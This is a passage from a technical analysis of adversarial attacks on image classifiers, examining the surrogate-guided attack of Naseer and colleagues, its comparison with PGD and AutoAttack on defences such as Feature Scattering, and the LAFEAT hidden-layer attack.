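The objective is also a poor test of success. With three classes, an ordinary cross-entropy above $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ means the label must be wrong. Here $R$ is 1.32, but the target still labels the picture correctly, so the attacker has to check the label separately.

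### When two negative logits multiply

The product of two negative numbers is positive, which is a problem for $R$. The arithmetic below uses the published formula and does not show how often this problem arises in real attacks.

Suppose that on some perturbed picture the target's logits are (3, −2, −1) and the surrogate's are (1, −3, 0), and class 1 is the true class. Both networks label the picture correctly, the target with 98% probability and the surrogate with 72%, and both give class 2 the lowest probability. Yet multiplying their logits class by class gives (3, 6, 0), so class 2 has the highest combined score. After dividing by the length of the target's logit vector, $R$ is 1.30, almost the same as in the previous example, where the surrogate did rank class 2 highest.

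The gradient is misleading too. Since the surrogate's logit for class 2 is negative, further lowering the target's logit for that class raises the product. $R$ increases by 0.43 per unit that the class 2 logit falls and by 0.28 per unit that the class 1 logit falls. A small change to the logits along this gradient therefore widens the gap between class 1 and class 2, moving the target further from predicting class 2. The step is still partly useful because it narrows the gap between class 1 and class 3.

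The underlying problem is that $R$ depends on where the surrogate's logits are centred, even though adding the same number to all of a network's logits changes none of its probabilities. In this example, adding 3 to each of the surrogate's logits gives (4, 0, 3), and $R$ drops from 1.30 to 0.06. Such a shift changes the cosines in $D$ but not the ordinary cross-entropy, the margin or the DLR.

With ten classes the effect may be milder. If a network's logits sum to roughly zero, a confident prediction has one large positive logit and nine small negative ones, and the product for the true class remains the largest. The wrong classes still have the wrong sign, so $R$ rewards lowering them. An attacker could avoid this by replacing the surrogate's logits with its probabilities, which are never negative, but that would differ from the published attack.

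### Why larger gradients cannot explain the result

Naseer and colleagues report that their loss produces larger gradients than the cross-entropy. Larger gradients cannot be what makes the attack stronger, at least on the defences at issue, because PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry. Their size matters only if the computer rounds a gradient to zero, and the logits of a heavily smoothed network are far too small to cause that.

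So the guidance can help only by changing signs. The gradient of the match-and-deceive loss has the form

$$\nabla_x (R - D) = \sum_i a_i \,\nabla_x f_i(x') + \sum_i b_i \,\nabla_x h_i(x'),$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the rates at which the objective changes with each network's logits. There are two ways for it to differ in direction from PGD's gradient. The first sum uses the same ingredients as PGD, the target's own logit gradients, but weights the classes differently. The second sum adds the surrogate's gradients, which PGD does not have at all.

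The second sum may matter more at a poor local optimum. When the target's cross-entropy has levelled off, or its gradient keeps pushing the search against the edge of the budget, the surrogate's gradient can still point in another direction and move the search on. The second sum can also create new points where the search stops because the two sums cancel.

The relative size of the two sums matters, although the overall size of the gradient does not. When the sums have opposite signs at a pixel, the one with the larger magnitude determines which way the pixel moves. A larger total gradient would therefore be informative if one knew how much of it came from the surrogate. Measuring the share of pixels whose step changes direction when the attacker switches from cross-entropy to the new loss would test the explanation better. So would measuring the strength of the attack when the attacker treats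 $h(x')$ as a constant in the gradient, which removes the second sum.

### Why a weakly robust surrogate guided best

Naseer and colleagues compared surrogates that had gone through different kinds of training. The best guide was a network trained with TRADES at $\beta = 1$. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that minimises

$$\mathrm{CE}(f(x), y) + \beta \,\max_{\delta}\, \mathrm{KL}\bigl(f(x) \,\|\, f(x+\delta)\bigr),$$

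where the KL term measures how far the worst perturbation shifts the predicted probabilities. A larger $\beta$ makes the network more robust at some cost in accuracy on clean pictures. A common setting is 6, so a network trained with $\beta = 1$ is only weakly robust.

The formula for $D$ suggests one reason. Lowering $D$ makes the target imitate the surrogate, which helps the attacker only if the surrogate is wrong. While the surrogate still labels $x'$ correctly, imitating it pulls the target towards the true class. If the surrogate's output in the worked example were (3, 1, 0), which is correct, instead of (1, 3, 0), the pull towards the surrogate would cancel about 78% of the push away from the target's clean output. With a more confident surrogate at (5, 1, 0), the pull would exceed the push, and lowering $D$ would move the target back towards class 1, the true class, although the cross-entropy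 term would still outweigh this effect.

A very robust surrogate would still classify many images correctly throughout the search and keep steering it in the wrong direction. An undefended network starts making mistakes after a step or two, but its gradients bear little resemblance to those of an adversarially trained target. A weakly robust network may be the best compromise, because it makes mistakes early and its gradients still resemble the target's.

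The ablation is consistent with this account but doesn't test it. The attacker could test it by recording how often each surrogate mislabels $x'$ during the search. If the account is right, among surrogates with similar gradients, those that mislabel $x'$ sooner should guide the attack better.

Research on transfer attacks offers another explanation that does not involve matching. In a transfer attack, the attacker makes an adversarial example for a surrogate and tries it on a different network. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) made targeted examples, which aim for one chosen wrong class, using ImageNet surrogates trained against perturbations of different sizes. They used 1,000 pictures, 300 steps and a budget of 16/255. With an undefended surrogate, 40.0% of the examples produced the chosen class on VGG16, an ordinary convolutional network.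 A slightly robust surrogate raised this to 78.8%, but one trained against perturbations ten times as large reached only 62.4%. The success rate peaked at about the same training perturbation size for all the convolutional targets.

They suggest that a highly robust surrogate does not use the fragile patterns that ordinary networks rely on, so attacks on it leave those patterns intact. If so, the best surrogate should depend on the target, and that is what they found. Against adversarially trained targets, the success rate kept rising as the surrogate became more robust. Examples from undefended surrogates did not transfer to those targets at all, even though the perturbations were larger than those the targets had been trained against.

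A network trained with Mask-AT (the single-step, label-smoothed procedure that Naseer and colleagues built to mislead PGD) falls between these two kinds of target. It has seen perturbed images during training, but its true robustness is low. If the best surrogate is one that roughly matches the target's true robustness, a weakly robust surrogate would suit this network, and $\beta = 1$ might no longer be the best choice against a defence with high true robustness.

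Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, explain the peak as a trade-off between two properties of the surrogate. One is smoothness, which they measure by the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the picture. On a smooth surrogate the gradient changes slowly, so a direction that works at one point is more likely to work at nearby points. The other is gradient similarity, the cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the target's. In their experiments, increasing the adversarial training budget steadily made surrogates smoother but their gradients less similar to those of ordinary targets. A small budget improved transfer and a large one harmed it. They hypothesize that similarity falls because adversarial training pictures no longer look like natural ones.

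A smooth surrogate should help a guided attack whether or not the matching term does. PGD gets stuck because the target's gradient is only valid locally, and the surrogate provides a direction that stays valid over a longer distance.

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), by contrast, found no clear link between a defended surrogate's own robustness and how well its attacks transfer. It ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by their accuracy under AutoAttack and picked one at random from each tenth of the ranking. The correlations between robustness and transfer ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, depending on the attack. With only ten models, a correlation must exceed about 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level, and a single coefficient would also miss a peak in transfer at intermediate robustness. The result is therefore weak evidence against such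 a peak, but it does show that robustness alone is a poor way to choose a surrogate. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) still describes the effect of adversarial training on transfer as underexplored.

### Architecture, distance and the two loss terms

When Naseer and colleagues varied the surrogate's architecture, accuracy under attack was 36.0%, 30.1% and 28.3%. The target's architecture also varied, so the spread of almost eight points may come from the targets. Isolating the surrogate's effect would require changing only the surrogate.

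Even then, a single network of each type would not be enough. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) compared two surrogates with the same architecture, training data and training algorithm, which differed only in their random weights. It tested 10,000 adversarial examples from each surrogate on 100 target models, and the transfer rates of the two differed noticeably. In the comparison of training methods, the advantage of TRADES at $\beta = 1$ could likewise be partly due to the luck of one training run.

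There is little reason to assume that the surrogate should have the same architecture as the target. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) found that a surrogate with the target's architecture and training procedure does not produce the strongest transfer attack. Of the surrogates it evaluated, the small ResNet-18 transferred best. The paper attributes this to the low curvature of the network's loss, which is close to the smoothness that Zhang and colleagues measure. The result suggests that a surrogate that takes little compute could guide the attack as well as one that takes much more.

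Naseer and colleagues also tested other distances and the contribution of each loss term. The published attack uses cosines and keeps both terms. The cosine has an advantage on label-smoothed targets, because their logits are so small that a Euclidean distance to a surrogate trained with hard labels would mostly reflect the difference in length between the two logit vectors. The attack could then shrink the distance by making the target more confident, even in the correct class.

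The length of the target's logits has no effect on $R$ either, because the formula divides by it, but the length of the surrogate's logits does. Doubling the surrogate's logits in the worked example raises $R$ from 1.32 to 1.87 and leaves $D$ at 0.77. If the surrogate's logits are very small, all the products are nearly equal and $R$ is almost flat around $\ln 3$. The surrogate's scale therefore sets the balance between the two terms. This complicates any ablation that changes the surrogate's training, since a network trained differently may guide better or worse simply because its logits are longer.

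Neither term is a complete attack objective. $D$ omits the correct label, so minimising it alone would copy the surrogate's answer even where that answer is right. $R$ includes the label but has the problem with negative logits. On the example (3, −2, −1), whether adding $D$ corrects the direction of the step depends on the target's clean output.

### Transfer and ensemble attacks with the same two networks

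A simpler way to use a surrogate is to attack only $h$ and then try the result on $f$. This avoids the target's misleading gradient, but the search uses no information from $f$. The attack can therefore stop at a perturbation that fools $h$ but not $f$, even if a slightly different one would have fooled both.

How much this matters depends on the target's true robustness. Adversarial examples transferred from an ordinary network broke Fu's smoothed network, which had almost no true robustness, but they were far less effective than PGD against Feature Scattering.

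The theory of Zhang and colleagues helps explain why transfer to a smoothed target is difficult. They derive a lower bound on the probability that an example transfers, and the bound decreases with

$$\sqrt{2 - 2S},$$

where $S$ is the lowest gradient similarity over all pictures. The square root is the distance between the two networks' gradients after scaling each to length one. It is 0 for identical directions, 1 at an angle of 60 degrees and 1.41 at a right angle. Since this is a lower bound, low similarity removes a guarantee but doesn't prove that transfer will fail.

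They also found that training a surrogate with label smoothing makes it smoother, but lowers its gradient similarity to the target and makes its attacks transfer less well. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so if smoothing one network turns its gradient away from that of an ordinary one, the angle is just as large when the smoothed network is the target.

A stronger alternative is to attack both networks together. Ensemble attacks normally combine several surrogates, because an update that works against several architectures is more likely to generalize. An attacker with full access to $f$ can include it in the ensemble. The simplest version adds the two cross-entropies, and another takes the cross-entropy of the average logits. The table shows how fast each objective changes with the logits of classes 1 and 2 in the worked example, where the target is still correct and the surrogate is already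 wrong.

| Objective | $f$, class 1 (true) | $f$, class 2 | $h$, class 1 (true) | $h$, class 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on $f$ (PGD) | −0.29 | 0.26 | 0 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy on $h$ (transfer) | 0 | 0 | −0.89 | 0.84 |
| Sum of the two cross-entropies | −0.29 | 0.26 | −0.89 | 0.84 |
| Cross-entropy on the average logits | −0.32 | 0.30 | −0.32 | 0.30 |
| Match-and-deceive | −0.38 | 0.57 | −0.51 | 0.31 |

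The sum of the cross-entropies puts about three times as much weight on the surrogate as on the target, even though the surrogate is already wrong and only the target's label matters. Averaging the logits weights the two networks equally here, but if the target were trained with label smoothing, the surrogate's much larger logits would dominate the average. The match-and-deceive loss avoids this problem by dividing the target's logits by their length. It also gives the target's rival class the largest weight in its row.

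Still, the last row looks a lot like an ensemble attack. All its signs are the same as for the sum and the average, and the surrogate receives nearly as much weight as the target. Much of the attack's strength may therefore come from adding a second network's gradients, as any ensemble would, and comparatively little from matching or from the product of logits. A fair test would compare G-PGA with an ensemble attack that uses the same surrogate and number of steps, and a tuned weight on each network. Comparing G-PGA with PGD cannot settle this, because PGD does not use the surrogate.

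## How the surrogate-guided attack compares with PGD

Naseer and colleagues tested the guided attack on defences with smoothed labels, where they suspected PGD was stalling, and on networks with ordinary adversarial training, where PGD had remained effective. On Feature Scattering, they ran PGD for 100 steps and the guided attack for 50.

| Network | Pictures | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under the guided attack |
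|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Scattering | CIFAR-10 | 68.6% | 40.9% |
| Feature Scattering | CIFAR-100 | 42.0% | 1.1% |
| Mądry's adversarial training, no smoothing | CIFAR-10 | 46.3% | 44.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the guided attack reverses the ranking of Feature Scattering and Mądry's adversarial training. Feature Scattering looks 22 points more robust under PGD but is 3 points less robust under the guided attack. On CIFAR-100, Feature Scattering turns out to have almost no robustness.

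The PGD figures are not artificially high. Zhang and Wang themselves reported 70.5% after 20 steps on CIFAR-10, so the further 80 steps gained only about two points. But "PGD" covers attacks of very different strength. Zhang and Wang also ran a version with the margin objective, and Croce and Hein list 60.6% as the originally reported robust accuracy. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) reports 54.63% for the same defence under PGD. The guided attack's advantage on CIFAR-10 therefore ranges from 14 to 30 points, depending on whose PGD it is compared with.

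AutoAttack is stronger than the guided attack against Feature Scattering on CIFAR-10. Croce and Hein report that it reduces accuracy to 36.64%, compared with 40.9% under the guided attack, and RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended networks, lists the same 36.64%. The two evaluations almost certainly used the same released network, because Naseer and colleagues' figures for two of AutoAttack's component attacks, 40.84% for untargeted FAB and 59.12% for Square Attack, match Croce and Hein's to the second decimal. The guided attack therefore overestimates this defence's robustness by at least 426 pictures in 10,000, although PGD overestimates it by far more.

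### How much room there was to improve

A better search direction can help only where PGD's direction was poor. Croce and Hein's results give a rough idea of how much room for improvement there was on different networks. The table compares Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, the AutoAttack component closest to ordinary PGD, with a targeted attack and the full ensemble.

| Network | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | AutoAttack |
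|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry's adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.04% |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 55.28% | 53.10% | 53.08% |
| Adversarial training, ImageNet (budget 4/255) | 31.0% | 27.7% | 27.6% |
| Feature Scattering, CIFAR-10 | 64.42% | 37.29% | 36.64% |
| Adversarial Interpolation, CIFAR-10 | 71.40% | 37.54% | 36.45% |

The whole ensemble improves on a single cross-entropy attack by 0.7 to 3.4 points on the first three networks, and by 28 and 35 points on Feature Scattering and Adversarial Interpolation, another defence from 2019. Any good attack should be expected to gain little on Mądry's network, so the guided attack's small gain there is not evidence that it is weak.

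The guided attack does best relative to AutoAttack here. It left the model with 44.0% accuracy, the same as the full ensemble to one decimal place, while each of the ensemble's four attacks left at least 44.28% on its own. The difference from the best of the four is only about 30 images, but matching an ensemble with one kind of search is a respectable result.

A surrogate that suggests where to go seems most useful on ImageNet, where an attacker can hardly target every wrong class in turn because there are 1,000 classes. Croce and Hein target only the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the clean picture. On the ImageNet network, this lowered accuracy to 27.7%, compared with 32.0% for the untargeted DLR loss with five restarts, and came within a tenth of a point of the full ensemble. A guided attack on ImageNet therefore has to beat a rule for choosing classes that takes little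 compute, and on networks without gradient masking it has little room to improve on that rule.

### The objective does most of the work

The guided attack differs from PGD on the cross-entropy in its objective and in its use of a second network. Some of the results on Feature Scattering let us roughly separate the effects of these two differences, because Naseer and colleagues also ran Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy, the DLR and guidance.

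| Auto-PGD on Feature Scattering | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 64.2% | 44.8% |
| DLR | 48.9% | 3.0% |
| With guidance | 41.7% | 0.71% |

On CIFAR-10, guidance lowers accuracy by 22.5 points more than the cross-entropy loss does. Simply replacing the cross-entropy with the DLR loss, which needs no second network, lowers it by 15.3 points, about two thirds as much. On CIFAR-100, the same replacement gives 41.8 of the 44.1 points, or 95%. The headline drop from 42.0% to 1.1% is therefore mostly due to the weakness of the cross-entropy as an attack loss.

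Part of the last 7.2 points on CIFAR-10 may come not from the surrogate but from the match-and-deceive loss, which weights the target's own classes differently from the DLR. There are also better objectives than the untargeted DLR that don't need a surrogate. The next table compares the guided attack's results with those of other attacks on Feature Scattering, none of which uses an auxiliary model.

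| Attack on Feature Scattering, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Margin terms optimised separately | 42.16% | Ma and colleagues |
| Auto-PGD with guidance | 41.7% | Naseer and colleagues |
| Guided attack, 50 steps | 40.9% | Naseer and colleagues |
| FAB, untargeted | 40.84% | Croce and Hein |
| FAB, targeted | 38.48% | Croce and Hein |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 37.29% | Croce and Hein |

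Untargeted FAB with five restarts does as well as 50 steps of the surrogate-guided attack. Targeting the DLR loss at one wrong class after another does clearly better. Switching from the untargeted to the targeted DLR loss improves the attack by 11.7 points on Feature Scattering and by 1.75 on Mądry's network, which suggests that a poor choice of target class is a large part of why attacks fail on Feature Scattering.

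The surrogate may be solving the same problem as the targeted attack, but less thoroughly. When it mislabels the perturbed picture, it in effect picks one class to aim for, whereas the targeted attack tries all nine and so cannot miss a good one. A simple control would replace the surrogate's logits with a fixed vector that favours the target network's second-ranked class and leave the rest of the loss unchanged. If accuracy stayed near 41%, the surrogate would be contributing little more than a choice of class. If it rose towards 49%, the surrogate's gradients would be contributing something that the DLR loss can't.

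The same figures support the claim by Naseer and colleagues that their attack needs no search for a good step size. With guidance, Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size, did slightly worse than the fixed-step version on CIFAR-10 (41.7% against 40.9%) and slightly better on CIFAR-100 (0.71% against 1.1%), so adjusting the step size gave no consistent benefit. Their claim that the attack needs no random restarts is harder to accept, because other attacks find adversarial examples for several hundred pictures on which a guided run fails. Restarts might not find those examples either, but omitting them is an advantage only if they would also fail.

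### Slow progress on SVHN

Comparing attacks after a fixed number of steps can also make it hard to tell a trapped search from a slow one. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, the model's accuracy under plain PGD was 60.6% after 10 steps and 25.7% after 100, so the last 90 steps succeeded on more than half of the images that had survived the first 10.

The most likely explanation for this behavior is that the gradient changed direction during the search, and PGD kept increasing the loss, but slowly. A search stuck at a poor local optimum or in a short cycle would not behave this way. Distance is also an unlikely explanation, because with steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255, a pixel can cross its whole allowed range in eight steps.

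Feature Scattering's accuracy on CIFAR-10, by contrast, fell only from 70.5% after 20 steps of PGD to 68.6% after 100, so PGD had nearly stopped making progress while thousands of images could still be broken. An attack that beats PGD on SVHN after 10 steps may simply be faster. To show that it escapes a local optimum, the tester would have to run PGD until accuracy levelled off, perhaps for 1,000 steps, and compare the guided attack with that result. A faster attack is useful, but more computation can make up for a slower one without a surrogate.

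### What guidance costs

Every guided step takes a forward and a backward pass through both the surrogate and the target. If the two networks are the same size, 50 guided steps use as much compute as 100 steps of PGD, so the main comparison on Feature Scattering is fair in terms of compute. With a smaller surrogate, the guided attack uses less compute than PGD. Comparing 100 guided steps with 100 steps of PGD would give the guided attack up to twice as much compute.

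Running times in seconds depend on the hardware, the batch size and the two architectures, and counts of passes are easier to compare across papers. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* gives such counts for AutoAttack on Feature Scattering: about 30 million forward and 8.2 million backward passes over the CIFAR-10 test set. Clean accuracy is 89.98%, so an attacker has 8,998 pictures to work on. Fifty guided steps on each, through two networks, come to

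$$8{,}998 \times 50 \times 2 \approx 0.9 \text{ million}$$

passes in each direction. AutoAttack needs roughly 33 times as many forward passes and 9 times as many backward passes, in return for a figure 4.3 points lower. Naseer and colleagues are right that their attack is cheap by this standard.

The targeted DLR attack is a closer competitor. It takes nine runs of 100 steps, so it needs at most 8.1 million passes in each direction, nine times as many as the guided attack. The true ratio is lower, because an attacker can drop a picture as soon as one run breaks it. The targeted attack lowers accuracy by 3.6 points more than the guided attack does. An informative experiment would give both attacks the same number of passes and plot accuracy as that number grows. The guided attack would probably lead at first, and the targeted attack must eventually overtake it unless longer runs or restarts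 let the guided attack break the pictures it now misses.

These comparisons leave out the training of the surrogate. Training it for 100 epochs on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures, with ten attack steps per picture, is a common recipe for TRADES and takes 50 million forward and 50 million backward passes for the attack steps alone. That is over 50 times as much computation as the guided attack itself and more than twice as much as AutoAttack. Compared with running AutoAttack, training a surrogate would start to save computation at about the third target. A laboratory that tests many networks on one dataset can spread the training over all of them, and one that downloads an existing network can avoid it. Somebody who wants to test a single classifier on private data can do neither, and AutoAttack, which needs only the target, would then be stronger and take less computation.

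Choosing the surrogate is a less obvious difficulty. If the best way to train it varies with the target, a tester has to repeat the comparison that favoured TRADES with $\beta = 1$ or risk a weak attack. The tester would then be tuning the surrogate's training instead of the step size.

### Guidance inside AutoAttack

Naseer and colleagues also combined guidance with the attacks in AutoAttack and report that this made the ensemble more efficient and faster to converge. The combination with Square Attack needs the most care. Square Attack on its own left Feature Scattering with 24.7% accuracy on CIFAR-100. The guided version first runs ten steps of the guided attack, then starts the random search from the perturbed images.

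Those ten steps alone bring accuracy down to 2.2%, so Square Attack can lower it by at most another 2.2 points. The combination is better described as a short guided attack followed by a random search for the adversarial examples it missed.

Square Attack with guided steps is also no longer a black-box attack, because those steps need the target's gradient. This defeats the purpose of including Square Attack in the ensemble. Croce and Hein chose members that work in different ways, so that at least one succeeds where the others fail, and the gradient-free search guards against defences that ruin gradients. If the guided steps fail on such a defence, the random search starts from wherever they ended. It may do no worse than from an ordinary start, but a success would no longer show that a gradient-free attack was enough. The right control would start Square Attack from ten steps of Auto-PGD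 on the DLR. A full run on the DLR left only 3.0% on this network, so much of the benefit might remain without a surrogate.

The savings in time depend strongly on how robust the target really is. AutoAttack's public code passes each picture to the next attack only if the earlier ones failed to break it. A quick, strong attack at the front therefore saves work on every picture it breaks. It saves nothing on pictures that survive all four attacks, and those are the expensive ones. On CIFAR-10, 3,664 pictures survive AutoAttack on Feature Scattering, and each takes the full 5,000 queries of Square Attack:

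$$3{,}664 \times 5{,}000 \approx 18.3 \text{ million}$$

forward passes, about 60% of the total. No guided attack at the front can reduce this part, unless it breaks pictures that AutoAttack cannot. On the CIFAR-100 network, where nearly every picture falls, the possible saving is much larger in relative terms. Guidance thus speeds up AutoAttack most on defences that hardly work, which is convenient for a quick check and of less use to somebody ranking good defences.

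An attack's worst failure matters as much as its average performance. Croce and Hein measured how far each attack in AutoAttack fell short of the best attack on the same network, across the deterministic defences they tested. The largest gap was under 12 points for the targeted DLR attack, 59 for targeted FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy. There is no comparable figure for the guided attack. Its 4.3-point gap to AutoAttack on Feature Scattering is encouraging, but Naseer and colleagues designed it for this type of defence.

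### Defences that add random noise

Naseer and colleagues also tested their attack on defences that add random noise, but they report the results only as charts. The test is reasonable, since a surrogate without noise gives the same gradient each time for the same input, which could make the search more stable. How much this helps depends on whether the surrogate's gradient points in a useful direction for attacking the defended model.

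If the target's average gradient at a pixel is $\mu$ and each draw of the noise adds a normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$, PGD moves that pixel in the right direction with probability $\Phi(t)$, where $t = |\mu|/\sigma$ and $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If the attacker averages $n$ draws, the error shrinks and the probability becomes $\Phi(t\sqrt{n})$. If the attacker instead adds a noise-free surrogate gradient of size $s\sigma$, the probability is $\Phi(t+s)$ if the surrogate gradient has the same sign as the target's average gradient and $\Phi(t-s)$ if it has the opposite sign.

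Take $t = 0.25$ and $s = 0.5$ as an example:

| Method | Passes through a network, per direction | Chance of the right step |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, one draw | 1 | 60% |
| PGD, average of two draws | 2 | 64% |
| Guided, surrogate agrees | 2 | 77% |
| Guided, surrogate disagrees | 2 | 40% |
| PGD, average of 20 draws | 20 | 87% |

With two passes each, guidance beats averaging if the surrogate agrees with the target at more than about 64% of such pixels. With enough passes, averaging still wins, and it doesn't risk following a wrong direction from the surrogate. But twenty draws take ten times as much computation as one guided step here, so a tester short on time might still prefer the surrogate.

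Croce and Hein also used 20 draws when they tested randomised defences with AutoAttack. They averaged 20 gradients at each step of Auto-PGD and modified Square Attack to accept a change only if it helped on average over 20 forward passes. They left out FAB because it returns images very close to the boundary between two classes, where a slightly different draw of the noise can restore the correct label. They measured lower robust accuracy than had been published for every randomised defence they tested, and for one it fell from 40.8% to 18.2%. Auto-PGD with the plain cross-entropy loss was the strongest single attack on these defences, so a poor objective was not the main obstacle to attacking them.

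A guided attack on a noisy defence therefore has to beat PGD with averaging before its success is evidence about the surrogate. Beating PGD with a single draw would show only that the single draw was too noisy. The attacker can also combine averaging with guidance by averaging the target's part of the gradient and computing the surrogate's part once, so the surrogate adds very little computation.

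### What other groups have found

No other group seems to have replicated the guided attack or included it in a comparison by October 2026, so all the figures for it come from its developers. The results for the comparison attacks are better supported. Three groups have evaluated Feature Scattering on CIFAR-10 with strong attacks that use no surrogate and got values between 36% and 43%. The lowest, 36.31%, comes from the attack introduced in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*.

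RobustBench lists a "best known" accuracy beside each network's AutoAttack accuracy, for cases where another evaluation found more adversarial examples. None of the notes on its CIFAR-10 leaderboard mentions the guided attack. That absence is weak evidence, because the leaderboard omits some results and still lists 36.64% as the best known accuracy for Feature Scattering. Networks have also become more robust since Feature Scattering, which ranks 88th of 99 entries, while the top entry keeps 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack. Nobody has published a test of the guided attack on networks near the top of the list, so we don't know whether a weakly robust surrogate can guide an attack on a very robust target.

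There is better support for the general idea that using a second network can reveal adversarial examples that a direct attack misses. One entry on RobustBench adds a neural ODE, which computes its output by solving a differential equation, to an existing adversarially trained network. Its accuracy was 71.28% under AutoAttack, but fell to 64.20% when the testers also transferred adversarial examples made on the original network with Auto-PGD. The original network keeps 66.56% by itself, so the added component seemed to raise robustness by nearly five points until the transfer attack showed that it had lowered it by more than two.

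*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) reports a similar result on a larger scale. The defence combines the predictions of an ensemble through an operator called CrossMax, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 61.8% on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100. The evaluation replaced CrossMax with a simple average, attacked that version and transferred the resulting adversarial examples to the full defence, which reliably lowered its accuracy. With up to 400 steps, gradients averaged over up to 100 draws and a margin-type objective, accuracy fell to about 11.3% on CIFAR-10 and 13.8% on CIFAR-100. These figures come from 100 test images, so they are uncertain by several percentage points, but the drop is far larger than that.

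Unlike in the guided attack, the second network in both cases was the target itself with the troublesome part removed, so it had nearly the same weights and made nearly the same mistakes. This may explain their success. The testers needed no matching loss, and for the transferred examples they did not need the target's gradient at all. Feature Scattering has no such part to remove, because it is an ordinary network with unusual weights. A surrogate for it has to be trained separately, and examples that Ma and colleagues transferred from an ordinary network hardly affected it. The argument for guiding the attack with both networks at once is strongest here, but a targeted attack on the target alone has so far done better.

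## LAFEAT: extra classifiers trained on the target's hidden layers

In *LAFEAT*, Yu, Gao and Xu (2021) trained small classifiers on the target's hidden layers and added the classifiers' scores to the attack objective. Each classifier's gradient passes through the target's lower layers and skips the layers above the one it was trained on. The attack does not need a separate network, which takes a lot of computation to train and may not make the same mistakes as the target.

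The hidden classifiers can help only if the obstacle is in the layers they skip. If a defence ruins gradients at the start of the network, for example with a non-differentiable step on the pixels, the hidden classifiers' gradients are ruined too. A surrogate model would not have this problem.

### Why hidden layers can stay vulnerable

Adversarial training penalises errors in the final output and puts no direct constraint on the layers in between. Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, studied what this does to the hidden layers. They cut a network at some layer into a lower part $a$ and an upper part $b$, so that $f(x) = b(a(x))$. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the most that its output can change per unit of change in its input, and for the two parts

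$$L_f \le L_a \, L_b .$$

A network is therefore stable if both its parts are stable, but it can also be stable when the upper part is very sensitive to changes that the lower part rarely produces.

To measure this, they ran PGD directly on the hidden values, with a budget at each layer proportional to the average change that ordinary adversarial examples cause there. On adversarially trained networks, the upper parts were less accurate under attack than the whole network. Their accuracy generally fell as the attacked layer got deeper, then recovered somewhat in the last few layers.

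But a real attacker can change only the pixels, which may not be enough to produce many of those hidden changes. Kumari and colleagues also tested this, with an attack that alternates between two searches. One finds hidden values that make the upper part err, and the other looks for pixels that reproduce those values. The attack was about as strong as PGD on CIFAR-10, where it left 47.46% accuracy compared with 47.41% for ten steps of PGD, and on CIFAR-100, where it left 22.87% compared with 23.01%. It was stronger on MNIST, where it left 90.78% compared with 92.52% for 100 steps of PGD. So on ordinary adversarially trained networks, targeting the weakness of the upper part gave an attacker little advantage over PGD.

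LAFEAT relies on a weakness in the target network's lower layers, where a permitted change to the pixels may already make the hidden features resemble those of another class. Yu and colleagues looked for this weakness in seven defences, most of which had high reported accuracy under PGD. They ran 100 steps of PGD on the loss of a single classifier trained on a hidden layer and ignored the target's output. The resulting images often fooled the whole network, even when the classifier used an early layer.

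### Training the classifiers and choosing a layer

Each hidden classifier averages every channel of its layer over the whole picture and applies one linear layer to the averages:

$$g(x) = \mathrm{pool}(a(x))\,\Phi + \eta .$$

For a layer with 640 channels and ten classes, the matrix $\Phi$ and the vector $\eta$ have 6,410 parameters in total. Yu and colleagues trained them with ordinary gradient descent until they converged, while keeping the whole target model fixed, including the running statistics of its normalisation layers.

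The classifiers need labelled pictures. Yu and colleagues used the target's training set, but saw negligible differences in attack strength when they used the pictures under attack instead, provided there were enough of them. The method is therefore practical for an attacker who has a trained network but not its training data. Training also takes little compute. Since the target never changes, an attacker who trains without random augmentation can compute the averages once, with a single forward pass per picture.

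The general form of the attack gives every layer a weight, but searching over all the weights would take too much computation. Yu and colleagues instead paired one hidden layer at a time with the output, weighted the two equally, and kept the layer that gave the strongest attack. This was usually the second-to-last residual block (a group of layers with a shortcut around it), so a tester can often use that block without searching. Against one defence, which trains with a prototype conformity loss, the sixth-last block worked best.

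### The combined objective

Let $m(z) = z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i$ be the lead of the true class over its strongest rival, and let $w$ be the weight on the hidden classifier. The attack combines the two sets of logits,

$$z = (1-w)\,\frac{f(x')}{m(f(x'))} + w\,\frac{g(x')}{m(g(x'))} ,$$

and maximises the cross-entropy of $z$ with the correct label. (The paper calls the weight $\beta$, but $\beta$ multiplies the hidden classifier in one of its equations and the output in its algorithm.)

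Dividing by the lead gives both classifiers a lead of 1, so very large logits no longer make the gradient vanish. The gradient computation has to treat the two denominators as constants, because otherwise the scaled lead would be 1 everywhere and the attack would gain nothing by reducing the real lead. *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors* (Yu and Xu, 2023) explains this for nearly the same loss without a hidden layer.

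Dividing the hidden classifier's gradient by its lead also gives that classifier more influence on the attack as it gets close to an error. When it misclassifies the input, the algorithm sets $w$ to zero for that step and attacks only the output.

### The full algorithm

A single run takes $I$ steps, numbered from 0:

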